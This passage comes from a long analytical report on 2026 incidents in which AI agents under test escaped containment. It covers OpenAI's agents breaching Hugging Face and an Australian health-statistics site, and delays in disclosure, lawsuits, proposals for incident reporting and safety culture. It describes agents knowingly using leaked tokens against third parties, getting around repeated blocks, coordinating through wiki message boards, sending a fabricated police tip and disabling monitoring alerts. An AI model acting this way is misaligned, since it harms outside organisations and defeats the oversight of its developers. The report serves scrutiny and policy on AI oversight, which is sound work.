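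OpenAI found the breach by searching billions of past runs after the Hugging Face attack, and its security team had documented the case by 12 August. On 10 September, 84 days after the breach, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that Katy Gallagher, the minister for the public service, admitted that staff checked the inbox only once a day and that it tended to attract hoaxes.

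Services Australia confirmed the server weakness on 15 September and took the website offline that evening. By then OpenAI had known about the weakness for at least 34 days, and the agency had been unaware of it for 30 of those days. The prime minister's office did not hear about it until 19 September, so Australia was responsible for part of the delay in alerting the wider government.

OpenAI also told the agency in the email that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, and officials repeated this in a briefing for the minister. But in its public statement on 28 September, which IT-Online relays, the company listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI attributed the four weeks between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, yet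 the email was still wrong about credentials, one of the facts the agency most urgently needed.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, rather than OpenAI, made the breach public on 23 September. He complained to Altman about the delay and called the way OpenAI had notified the agency unacceptable. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Smalley and Greig (2026) reported in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that the company acknowledged it should have done more to promptly tell and work with the government.

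A parliamentary inquiry questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Altman declined to appear and sent Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, who opened with an apology and said the company's response "was not good enough", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to the organisations concerned, but had since learned that it was better to inform them "even with partial information".

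Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed Services Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not emailed. This counts in OpenAI's favour, since it reported something it could probably have kept quiet. Kwon's answer also supports the complaint by Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, in SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'* that the public relies on OpenAI's goodwill to learn what is happening.

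### How quickly each company disclosed

The table compares the main cases. "Not established" means the date is unclear from the public accounts discussed here. All dates are in 2026.

| Case | When it happened | When the company knew | When it told those affected | When the public learned | What prompted disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July | Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion on 16 July |
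| OpenAI, Medicare | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September | OpenAI's review of old runs, then the prime minister's announcement |
| OpenAI, German wiki | Earlier in the year | Not established | Not established | Early September | A Reuters investigation |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April | Late July | Two victims by the end of July | End of July | A review that followed OpenAI's disclosure |
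| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | Not established | September | A search for material to give METR |
| Meta | Not established | After Anthropic alerted Irregular on 27 July | Not established | By August | A warning from Irregular |
| Google | May | Not established | Not established | About four months later | Google confirmed it for a news report |

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, but took 29 days to tell Services Australia. Services Australia suspected nothing, whereas Hugging Face had already gone public and its investigators had the name of OpenAI's package server, so they might soon have identified OpenAI themselves.

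The wiki case fits the same pattern. After Reuters reported that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German site, the company confirmed that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026). The three cases suggest that outside pressure sped up OpenAI's answers, but they are too few to establish a motive, and the Medicare case was one of many that the company was sorting through.

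Anthropic is a partial counterexample. It searched its own records without having been accused of anything, and published its findings within days of discovering the first three incidents. At the Sydney hearing, Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, said Anthropic had found no unauthorised activity on Australian government systems and would report any "within a matter of days, or sooner".

A company can keep a promise to report every case promptly after discovery and still reach the victims months late, because the promise applies only once the company notices the incident. TechRadar cites Anthropic's admission that one of its models sent a fabricated tip to Philadelphia police on 18 July and that the company failed to detect it for 72 days. The January incident went unnoticed for even longer.

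OpenAI conceded in September that the industry had no agreed rules for this. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* quotes a post in which the company wrote that it was "past time" to define them. On 16 September, OpenAI published a reporting framework with six cases. The framework sets a target of six business days for publishing cases that are ready for disclosure, and 12 for those needing a minor investigation. Cases affecting a third party go on a "Slow Track", with an initial notice "as soon as possible".

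The Medicare breach was not among the six, although OpenAI had emailed Services Australia six days earlier. Leaving it out was defensible because the agency had taken its vulnerable website offline only the day before. As a general policy, however, the framework sets its vaguest deadline for cases where outsiders have the most at stake. Slow public notice would be easier to accept if OpenAI also promised to tell the victim privately within a fixed time.

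The known scale of the problem has grown as OpenAI has searched further. In July, the company said its models had used other people's accounts in a small number of cases. By October, it had informed more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. It had extended the search back to November 2025 and was spending over $500,000 a day on the review, using about 7,000 graphics processors to examine some 50 petabytes of data. The July statement described what OpenAI had found by then, and the later figure includes more kinds of incident. Even so, anyone who took the July count as a measure of the whole problem would have been badly misled.

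### Facts, admissions, repairs, blame and silence

New facts are the most useful thing a company can offer, because other people can act on them. After OpenAI named Artifactory on 28 July, any business that used it knew to look for an update.

Some admissions are much more useful than others. OpenAI wrote in August that the Hugging Face incident "should never have occurred", which few would dispute. Kwon's admission was more useful because he said that a specific decision, waiting for more facts, had been wrong, and the next victim can hold the company to that.

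OpenAI also answered critics by promising, in its August post, clearer rules about which teams must respond to a warning, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. These rules address the failures of June and July fairly directly. But outsiders usually need another incident or an independent check to learn whether such rules work, and the misconfiguration of 20 September came less than four weeks after the promise.

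Meta and OpenAI blamed their contractor, Irregular, for their other test incidents, whereas Anthropic accepted responsibility for the repairs.

OpenAI did not answer the questions about its prompt and the Critical threshold, and none of the four companies that Martin approached would discuss possible legal action. Lawyers often advise clients to say nothing while a case is possible, so one can infer little from silence about liability. Silence is harder to excuse on a technical question such as the one about the prompt, which OpenAI could have answered without exposing anyone to attack.

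### Did the agents "go rogue"?

Critics of the word "rogue" think it moves attention from the company to the machine. Woodward told Scientific American in July that the agent had not gone rogue but had cheated to complete a task OpenAI had given it. Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, accepted the word to mean that the behaviour had gone far beyond what OpenAI intended, without implying that the model had developed malicious goals. He said hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to solve the problem.

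A second objection concerns money. Olson, in *OpenAI’s breach of Hugging Face*, raised what she called a cynical interpretation, that dramatic accidents support a story about extraordinarily powerful AI and so help the leading companies attract investment and staff. She thought the simpler lesson, that companies were finding it harder to contain their models, was more important. (She also called them "rogue agents" in the same column.)

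Platformer called the idea that the incident was a marketing stunt ridiculous, since OpenAI had lost control of its models, they had hacked one of its partners, and the company had taken days to notice. The columnist allowed that OpenAI might benefit from presenting a security failure as proof of its models' ability, but doubted that this could outweigh the damage. He is right that the incident was not a stunt, but the milder suspicion that OpenAI might use it to advertise the models' ability has some support in the company's first notice, which invited applications for access to them. OpenAI had a real defensive reason to make the offer, but an accident report was a poor place for it.

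Those who disagree worry that blaming the sandbox hides what the models chose to do, and the evidence for this has become stronger since July. The reasoning that OpenAI published in August rules out simple ignorance. One agent wrote that it was attacking a third party with a leaked token and that this was "arguably unauthorized", then continued in order to get the solution. This counts against Forlini's suggestion, in an account of the Hugging Face report, that the models might not have regarded their work as cheating. The agent did show some caution. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, was struck that whenever it made a potentially destructive request to a cloud service, it asked only for a simulation.

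Other agents read the same message board, recognised the hacking as unethical and left. They had the same sandbox as the agents that joined in, so its weaknesses explain why agents could attack Hugging Face but not why some did and others refused.

The Medicare breach further weakens Woodward's objection that "It was asked to do something, and it did it." In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had told the agents to hack something, so one could argue that they merely picked the wrong target. But in the Medicare case, OpenAI had asked the agent for a statistic, and Albanese said the agent found ways around repeated blocks.

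OpenAI's August post warns of agents taking dangerous actions "that no human directed", but this description can obscure human decisions. No one told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but people at OpenAI set some tasks that may have had no solution, switched off the usual protections and restarted the tests with a rebuilt version of a server that agents had already taken over. Kwon's description of the Australian breaches as accidental has a similar weakness, since it covers the company's lack of intent but not its lack of control.

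Platformer argued that a developer can be fully responsible for its models even when it does not fully control them. This is the most sensible position, and it makes the word "rogue" less important. The word adds little to an account that covers who set the task, which limits were missing and what the agent did after recognising that they were missing.

### When is delay justified?

A developer sometimes has good reason to delay describing an unpatched flaw in widely used software, because criminals can exploit the flaw before other users have a fix. OpenAI withheld Artifactory's name on 21 July and gave it a week later, when Forlini reported that JFrog, which makes Artifactory, had fixed the vulnerability. Few people outside the company needed the name that week, and the delay may have protected many of JFrog's customers.

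This argument works against OpenAI in the Medicare case. The flaw was in Services Australia's website, so only the agency could fix it, and keeping it secret from the agency protected nobody. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, which covers flaws it finds in other people's software, lists the security of third parties and the public interest among the reasons for disclosure. A private warning in August would have been consistent with that policy and would not have given attackers any information.

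Another reason to wait is that early accounts, written before the forensic work is finished, are often wrong. In late July, Hugging Face had to amend its report to clarify that the agents had not compromised Modal, the cloud company whose customer's application they had used. Even a day of such confusion can be expensive for a business that sells computing. OpenAI's first explanation of the attack, that the agents were trying to get the test solutions, also needed revision after the outside investigators read the transcripts.

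The people affected need to know which system an agent entered, when it did so, and whom to call, so that they can preserve their logs and replace their passwords. They can do this without a finished explanation. Hugging Face published a useful notice three days after it had locked out the last agents, although it still did not know which model had attacked it, as Willison noted at the time.

The victim of a breach may also delay telling the public. On 18 September, the head of cybersecurity at Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach without mutual agreement. The request was reasonable because the agency was still checking its logs. OpenAI alone was therefore responsible for the 29 days before its email, but not for all of the 13 days between the email and the prime minister's announcement.

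A developer can withhold the details of a flaw until there is a fix, and its account of the causes until it has examined the evidence, but neither reason justifies delaying a warning to the victim. OpenAI could have sent Services Australia a short warning on 12 August, corrected it as the review continued, and still published the full account in September.

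## What have governments done with the criticism?

Since July 2026, governments have asked developers many questions but created few enforceable duties that clearly cover pre-release testing. The main US federal response was a voluntary agreement. California went further and sued OpenAI on 16 November over how it tests its models. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

### Who has to answer the questions

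Members of Congress have sent letters about the incidents, which a company can ignore without breaking the law, though it may suffer bad publicity. In September, Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry. A Senate inquiry can go further than a letter because Senate committees can issue subpoenas, and the Senate can go to court or seek a prosecution for contempt if a company defies them. Congress can ask about internal tests as easily as about products, but an inquiry cannot by itself order a company to repair a sandbox.

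METR testified to Congress that many frontier developers mainly use other AI systems to watch the models they test, or try to restrain those models through prompts, according to Johnson (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, opened an industry-wide inquiry in the summer and confirmed it on 30 September, as CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reported. About two weeks later, it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. The subpoenas are for documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, and the agency plans to subpoena third parties too, according to an Axios report cited in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. If a company refuses to comply, the FTC can ask a federal court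 to enforce the subpoena.

The inquiry concerns unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The July attack doesn't fit those terms well, because OpenAI had never sold the model behind most of it. The FTC would have a simpler case if a company had misled its customers about how securely it tests, since the false assurance could be deceptive even if the tested model never went on sale.

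The European Commission has sent binding requests for information about security practices. If the provider of a general-purpose model fails to comply or gives a misleading answer, the EU's AI Act allows the Commission to fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also requires providers of the most capable models to reduce serious risks and protect their infrastructure. But it generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so a developer could argue that the Act doesn't cover an internal model like the one behind most of the July attack.

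Fifteen American states have also jointly demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The announcement wrongly states that OpenAI had "released" the experimental model. The mistake matters because a law that covers only released products might not apply to the attack.

### A voluntary auditor and a compulsory one

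On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. ABC News quoted House Speaker Mike Johnson as calling the commitments voluntary, while Trump said the agreement was "morally" binding. The Accord sets no legal penalty for a company that refuses to cooperate with its auditor.

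An auditor of internal controls could examine pre-release testing, but the audit's value would depend on how thorough it was. A thorough auditor at OpenAI in early July would have tried to reach the internet through the package proxy, found the alert of 27 June and asked why the run continued. An auditor who only checked whether OpenAI had a monitoring policy could have given the company a good report.

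Illinois law will require audits of large developers starting in 2028. This will give the state an obligation to enforce, which the federal government lacks under the Accord. The audits will help with containment only if auditors can inspect the test environments as well as the company's safety documents. The wait is also long for this kind of risk, since OpenAI's agents went from leaving notes on a server to attacking another company in about two months.

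Some members of Congress have proposed a bill that would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them for independent security audits, according to CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*. Those audits might not cover the networks on which companies test the models, depending on the bill's wording.

| Action | Does it reach testing before release? | What can happen if a company refuses |
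|---|---|---|
| Letters from Congress | Yes, if the letter asks about it | No legal penalty |
| Senate inquiry | Yes | A subpoena, then court action or a contempt case |
| FTC inquiry | Partly, where testing involves unfair or deceptive conduct | A court order to comply |
| European Commission requests | Partly, because the AI Act exempts much research and testing | A fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
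| White House Accord | Possibly, through the audit of internal controls | No legal penalty |
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | Only if auditors can inspect test environments | The state can enforce the duty |
| California's lawsuit | Yes, testing is its main subject | A court can compel evidence and, if the state wins, order changes |

### California's case against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. He then served a subpoena on OpenAI and, less than seven weeks later, filed what CNA calls the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and the company OpenAI Group as defendants. The state still has to prove its allegations.

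The state first claims that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, while removing protections and ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI failed to provide the continuous monitoring described in its own Preparedness Framework, according to an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). If he is right, breaking a voluntary promise can have legal consequences because it may make the company's public statements misleading.

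The second claim is that OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning a harm that affects a community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that the danger of unsafe testing outweighs its social value. Californian courts have applied nuisance law to industrial hazards before. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeal court upheld a ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing of the danger. The lead paint was already in those homes, whereas Bonta relies partly on attacks that have not happened, including attacks on hospitals and power grids, which NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) lists among the state's concerns.

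OpenAI's technical report supports Bonta's allegation about missed warnings, since its staff had seen agents misuse the package proxy before the attack. But the report conflicts with his statement that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it. According to OpenAI, its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and its staff found the link the next day and contacted Hugging Face.

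#### The 80 incidents

According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents" in a statement quoted in AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). IBTimes UK cautions that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

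NPR notes that 80 cases is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly. The figure is hard to compare with the more than 100 organisations OpenAI had notified by October, because one loss of control may affect several organisations, and an agent may have touched an organisation's systems without harming them. No one can say how serious the 80 cases are until OpenAI or the court explains what counted as losing control.

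#### What the state wants

Bonta has asked the court for injunctions and an end to the alleged nuisance. He also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay civil penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each violation.

If the court counted 80 incidents once against each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000. OpenAI was spending more than that every day on its search of old runs. The total could be far larger if the court counted each misleading statement once for every person who received it. Even so, an order to change how OpenAI tests would probably improve security more than the penalties would.

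Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, sees two possible benefits in the lawsuit (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). A judge could order better monitoring and other safeguards, and discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow points out that the public may learn much less if the parties settle before trial.

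#### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, complained that California seemed to be singling out his company for a problem that all the major developers have found. He pointed to the company's technical and independent reports, its stronger safeguards and its new framework for identifying misbehaviour (quoted in Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

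Pusateri is right that Anthropic, Meta and Google have had incidents too. This may be a good argument for a rule that covers every developer, but it does not rebut the allegation that OpenAI misled the public about its own tests. On 12 November, four non-profit groups (Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI) filed a separate *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Under the same law, private plaintiffs, unlike the attorney general, generally have to show that they lost money or property, so the groups may have more trouble getting their case heard.

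The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI has cooperated. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI told Myrow that it had briefed Bonta's office several times and had not stonewalled. Both accounts could be true, since a company can brief investigators many times and still withhold the internal messages they need.

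OpenAI also told Myrow that it had not identified another incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. In response, the state cites the June breach of the Australian health statistics site. The Hugging Face attack was larger and went deeper, but that is a weak defence, because several smaller escapes could show that the problem was systematic even if none did as much damage.

### What a reporting law would have to cover

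California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. These incidents include a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. They also include a model using deception to defeat its developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

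The Hugging Face attack injured nobody. OpenAI could dispute whether the agents' concealment met the second definition, and the Medicare breach looks even less likely to qualify. A law that defines an incident by its worst possible results can miss most of the 2026 incidents, even if it sets a strict deadline.

A better trigger for reporting these cases would be the failure of containment. A developer would have to report when an agent entered a system outside the test or took control of shared infrastructure it had no permission to administer. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had a reportable incident by 5 July, when its responders found that agents had taken over the package proxy. If developers also had to warn victims within 72 hours, Services Australia would have heard about its vulnerable website by 15 August, 26 days before it did.

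Near misses need different treatment, because there are many of them and a company can easily dismiss one as unimportant. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase of Georgetown University proposed combining compulsory reports with voluntary ones and reports from the public. Aviation similarly requires operators to report accidents and lets pilots and other staff confidentially report smaller errors to a NASA programme. AI developers could use a confidential channel like this to report an agent that left messages on a server but had not yet escaped.

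### An accident investigator for AI

After an incident is reported to the authorities, somebody still has to find out why it happened. The usual model for this investigator is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates air crashes and other transport accidents. It can enter accident sites, issue subpoenas and question witnesses. It determines the probable cause and recommends changes, but it cannot fine an airline or order it to stop flying. The law also keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, so that its investigators can concentrate on causes.

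The United States tried something similar for cyber security in 2022, when the Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, which had no power to issue subpoenas. In 2024, the board concluded that a major intrusion into Microsoft's email service was preventable and that the company's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft corrected its public explanation of the intrusion only after the board questioned it repeatedly. The department dismissed the board's members in January 2025. The board had produced a useful investigation through voluntary cooperation, but it also depended on the government's continued support.

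#### What it could have done in July

If an AI accident board with the NTSB's powers had existed in July 2026, and developers had been required to report containment failures to it, OpenAI would have notified the board after finding the compromised proxy on 5 July. The board probably could not have prevented the restart two days later, because it would have had little time and no authority to forbid it. But if the board had called to ask who had approved the restart and on what evidence, OpenAI's managers might have reconsidered the earlier warnings.

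The board's advantages over METR would have been clearer after 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face. Investigators from METR and Redwood arrived nine days later and could not experiment on the main research model because OpenAI had already shut it down. The board could have ordered OpenAI to preserve a working copy and had specialists replay parts of the attack on an isolated machine. Such replays can change the interpretation of an incident, as Anthropic's did.

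A board could also have asked why staff let the run continue on 27 June, a question outside the scope that METR and Redwood had agreed with OpenAI. It could have summoned the on-call staff, read the messages between teams and interviewed whoever approved the restart on 7 July. If their memories differed, it could have checked them against the alert records.

METR had to ask OpenAI for each set of data. A board could have subpoenaed that data and obtained records from Hugging Face, JFrog and the cloud companies whose services the agents used. The board would also have decided what to publish. It would still have had to protect trade secrets and unpatched flaws, but OpenAI could not have removed a passage just because it was based on non-public information.

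A board might also have helped other developers sooner. Within days of learning about the package proxy, it could have urged every developer to check its own. Once Anthropic found its incidents in late July, the board could have requested records from Irregular and every developer that used it, and perhaps worked out how many victims there were in total.

METR had an important advantage in speed. Its investigators published a detailed report four weeks after first arriving at OpenAI, while the NTSB often takes a year or more to finish a major case. In a year, the models and the test environment would have changed. An AI board would have to publish preliminary findings within weeks, and might hire METR to analyse transcripts while its own staff investigated the company.

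### Secrecy, candour and a shortage of auditors

Disclosing a flaw before it is patched can help attackers, so a law should separate the public report from a confidential one that goes to the regulator at once. But a government collection of unpatched flaws would be a valuable target. In January 2024, hackers broke into a system where CISA kept security information about chemical plants, although the agency found no evidence that they took data. Incident reports should therefore describe a flaw's effects and leave out working attack code.

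The worry about candour is harder to dismiss, because Bonta's complaint relies heavily on things OpenAI published or told his office. According to the Associated Press, he also cites the company's October disclosure that agents used inside OpenAI could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, as well as its later research on supervising more capable models. Lawyers at other developers may conclude that shorter reports are legally safer.

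A reporting duty could discourage companies from looking for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its old runs. If the duty begins only when a company discovers an incident, the company can avoid reporting by searching less. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring developers to keep their logs and search them regularly. They could also treat incidents that a company finds and reports promptly more leniently than those it misses or hides. Finally, they could follow the NTSB's example and keep an investigator's report out of damages cases, but let victims use the underlying evidence.

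The status quo does not guarantee candour either. OpenAI's senior executive gave some of his frankest answers about the Medicare breach when Australian politicians questioned him. Compulsory reporting would also stop a company that disclosed its incidents from looking worse than a competitor that kept quiet.

The main practical difficulty may be finding enough qualified auditors. Even Irregular, which had as much relevant experience as almost anyone, left its own environments open. Requiring many audits at once could create demand for inexperienced firms that mainly check documents.

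Some of the work does not require rare expertise, however. A penetration tester, someone paid to break into systems and report the weaknesses, can check whether a supposedly offline machine reaches the internet. Accountants and security auditors know how to trace an alert to the person who dealt with it. Governments could start with these checks and reserve the few specialists in AI behaviour for transcripts and replays. An accident board would need fewer of these specialists than a system of annual audits, because it would investigate only the most serious cases. The NTSB also borrows engineers from manufacturers and airlines, who work under its direction. An AI board could do the same, as long as a company's staff did not decide the board's conclusions about that company.

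## Does the record show a weak safety culture?

OpenAI's record up to July 2026 contains serious signs of a weak safety culture. Employees say executives received a specific warning about monitoring but prioritized the release schedule. Since the attack on Hugging Face became public, the company has sacrificed much more for safety. Outsiders know far less about how Anthropic, Meta and Google operate internally, so they cannot tell whether those companies are better run.

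### Where the idea comes from

On 26 April 1986, a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant exploded while operators were running a safety test with some of its protective systems switched off. Later that year, a group advising the International Atomic Energy Agency introduced the term "safety culture" in its report on the accident. In 1991, the group defined the term roughly as the characteristics and attitudes that lead an organisation and its people to treat safety as the overriding priority.

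The group's first report mainly blamed the operators. It revised that view in 1992, after learning more about the reactor's design. Inserting the control rods, which should have shut the reactor down, could briefly raise its power instead. Engineers had seen this at another plant in 1983, but nobody had corrected the fault, and the operators at Chernobyl did not know how dangerous it was. The group now found a weak safety culture among the designers and regulators as well as at the plant.

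The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986 after hot gas leaked past a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets. Engineers at NASA and its contractor had seen damage to these seals since 1981. Each time, they analysed the damage, found reasons to accept it and flew again, until they regarded it as normal. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". She also found that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, so an inspector looking for broken rules would have missed the problem.

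Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Even the most junior sailor on a carrier's deck has the authority and the duty to stop flights if they see a danger. In one well-known case, a sailor reported that he had lost a tool on deck, where it could have wrecked a jet engine. The ship sent its aircraft to land bases until the crew found the tool, and the next day officers commended the sailor at a ceremony.

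Outsiders can use these studies to decide what to ask about an AI company. Some engineers knew about the fault in the Chernobyl reactor but the operators did not, so one question is whether warnings reach people who can act on them. Vaughan's work suggests asking whether the company investigates its near misses or gets used to them. On the carrier, a junior sailor could stop work, his officers thanked him for reporting his own mistake, and the ship gave up hours of flying because of one lost tool. Outsiders can look for similar behaviour in an AI company.

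### Did warnings reach people who could act?

Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives because they feared the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. The employees say the company added no security measures. Two employees also told the newspaper that staff had raised concerns about testing for months, and that managers had dismissed the concerns or acted too slowly.

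The newspaper's reporters saw messages in which the employees raised these worries, but readers cannot see the full exchange. The newspaper is also suing OpenAI over copyright. Drew Pusateri, OpenAI's spokesman, said the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. In his quoted reply, he did not dispute that the exchange took place.

The emails are more damaging than OpenAI's failure to pass on what its staff saw in May and June, because they reached top executives, while leaders can say they did not know about the message board. The emails were also about monitoring, and nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning when the agents attacked Hugging Face.

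In July, the Financial Times reported another warning, that OpenAI's training approach could lead to a breakaway hacking incident. The report drew on more than half a dozen people with knowledge of the matter, some of whom mentioned the warning. OODA Loop's *OpenAI hacking incident exposes mounting risks in AI arms race* reproduces the report's opening.

These people were unnamed and spoke after the accident, when they may have wrongly remembered predicting it. But OpenAI's August report later confirmed that training had rewarded agents for probing beyond their environment, which fits the warning. The Financial Times report is plausible, but the emails are better evidence because their dates don't depend on anyone's memory.

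The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports earlier warnings. It cites five people who said that some staff had raised concerns about security practices even before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. These staff went to top leaders and the board, and some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security. They worried mainly that outsiders could steal the company's secrets, not that an agent could escape a test, but the complaint that speed came before security is the same.

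### Could anyone stop the work?

OpenAI's on-call staff could advise stopping a test, and on 27 June they advised against stopping one. Nobody has said publicly whether an engineer who disagreed could have stopped the run without anyone else's approval, as a sailor on an aircraft carrier could. Stops were also slow, coming more than five hours after the alert on 19 July and about two and a half hours after the one in September.

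AISI stopped all its runs within an hour in July, but it had far fewer to stop. Its staff also had an easier decision, because data leaving through Tor is hard to mistake for normal test traffic.

IANS recommends deciding in advance which kinds of agent behaviour count as an incident, such as unauthorised access or attempts to bypass controls, and what staff must then do. Such a rule would have helped on 27 June. It would require anyone who wants to continue a test after an incident to explain why, so a junior employee would not have to justify stopping an expensive test, possibly to people who are waiting for the results.

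OpenAI's leaders could stop work when they chose to. According to OpenAI, by 25 July they had shut down nearly all work on the model behind most of the attack and on the models derived from it. So in July the company was weak mainly in the first hours after an alert, before senior people were involved.

### Did the companies learn from near misses?

OpenAI had a chance to learn from a smaller failure when its staff found the compromised package proxy on 5 July. If they had investigated properly, they would have checked how long agents had been misusing the server, and would probably have found the team that had seen the message board in May.

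Vaughan's idea of the normalization of deviance only partly fits this case. It describes people who see the same oddity repeatedly and learn to accept it, but the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the earlier sightings, so they had not become used to them. The decision on 27 June comes closest, because responders understood what the agents were doing and let them continue, though one such decision is not enough to show a habit.

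AISI's incident is a better match for NASA's case because the institute also kept accepting a risk it had once judged tolerable. AISI exists to make AI safer and has no model to sell, so the same mistake can evidently happen where people care a great deal about safety.

Anthropic searched its own past runs even though nobody had accused it of anything, which counts in its favour. But it began the search only after OpenAI's accident, half a year after its own incident in January.

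Even so, learning from a competitor's accident is a good sign, and airlines have long learned from one another's crashes. Ethan Perez, who leads Anthropic's alignment team, wrote that the right response was to "act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to us", according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*. He said no laboratory had a robust solution to these problems. OpenAI has since searched its own past runs too.

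### Was it safe to report bad news?

In September, OpenAI's security staff asked three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones. The company suspected them of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that security officers found some of the three had set their messages to disappear, and that OpenAI dismissed all three a week later.

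OpenAI and the three researchers it fired disagree about the reason. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that the researchers had broken "clear policies for handling sensitive information" and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. The three believe the company punished them for being outspoken about safety, according to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026). They told the Journal that they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

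Wang says OpenAI told her the reason was that she had accessed a manager's email. She says she had this access for recruitment work and asked for it to be removed when the work ended. She says she later opened a sensitive message by accident and immediately told the manager. If her account is complete, the company punished someone for a mistake she had reported herself, which is the opposite of what the officers on the carrier did. But OpenAI says the three did more than share information with an outside organisation, and it has not published the findings of its investigation.

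Outsiders can't tell who is right, but the effect on safety culture depends more on what the remaining employees believe. In an open letter on 8 October, the three fired employees warned that their dismissal could stop others from speaking openly about risks. They have an interest in saying so, but the concern is reasonable.

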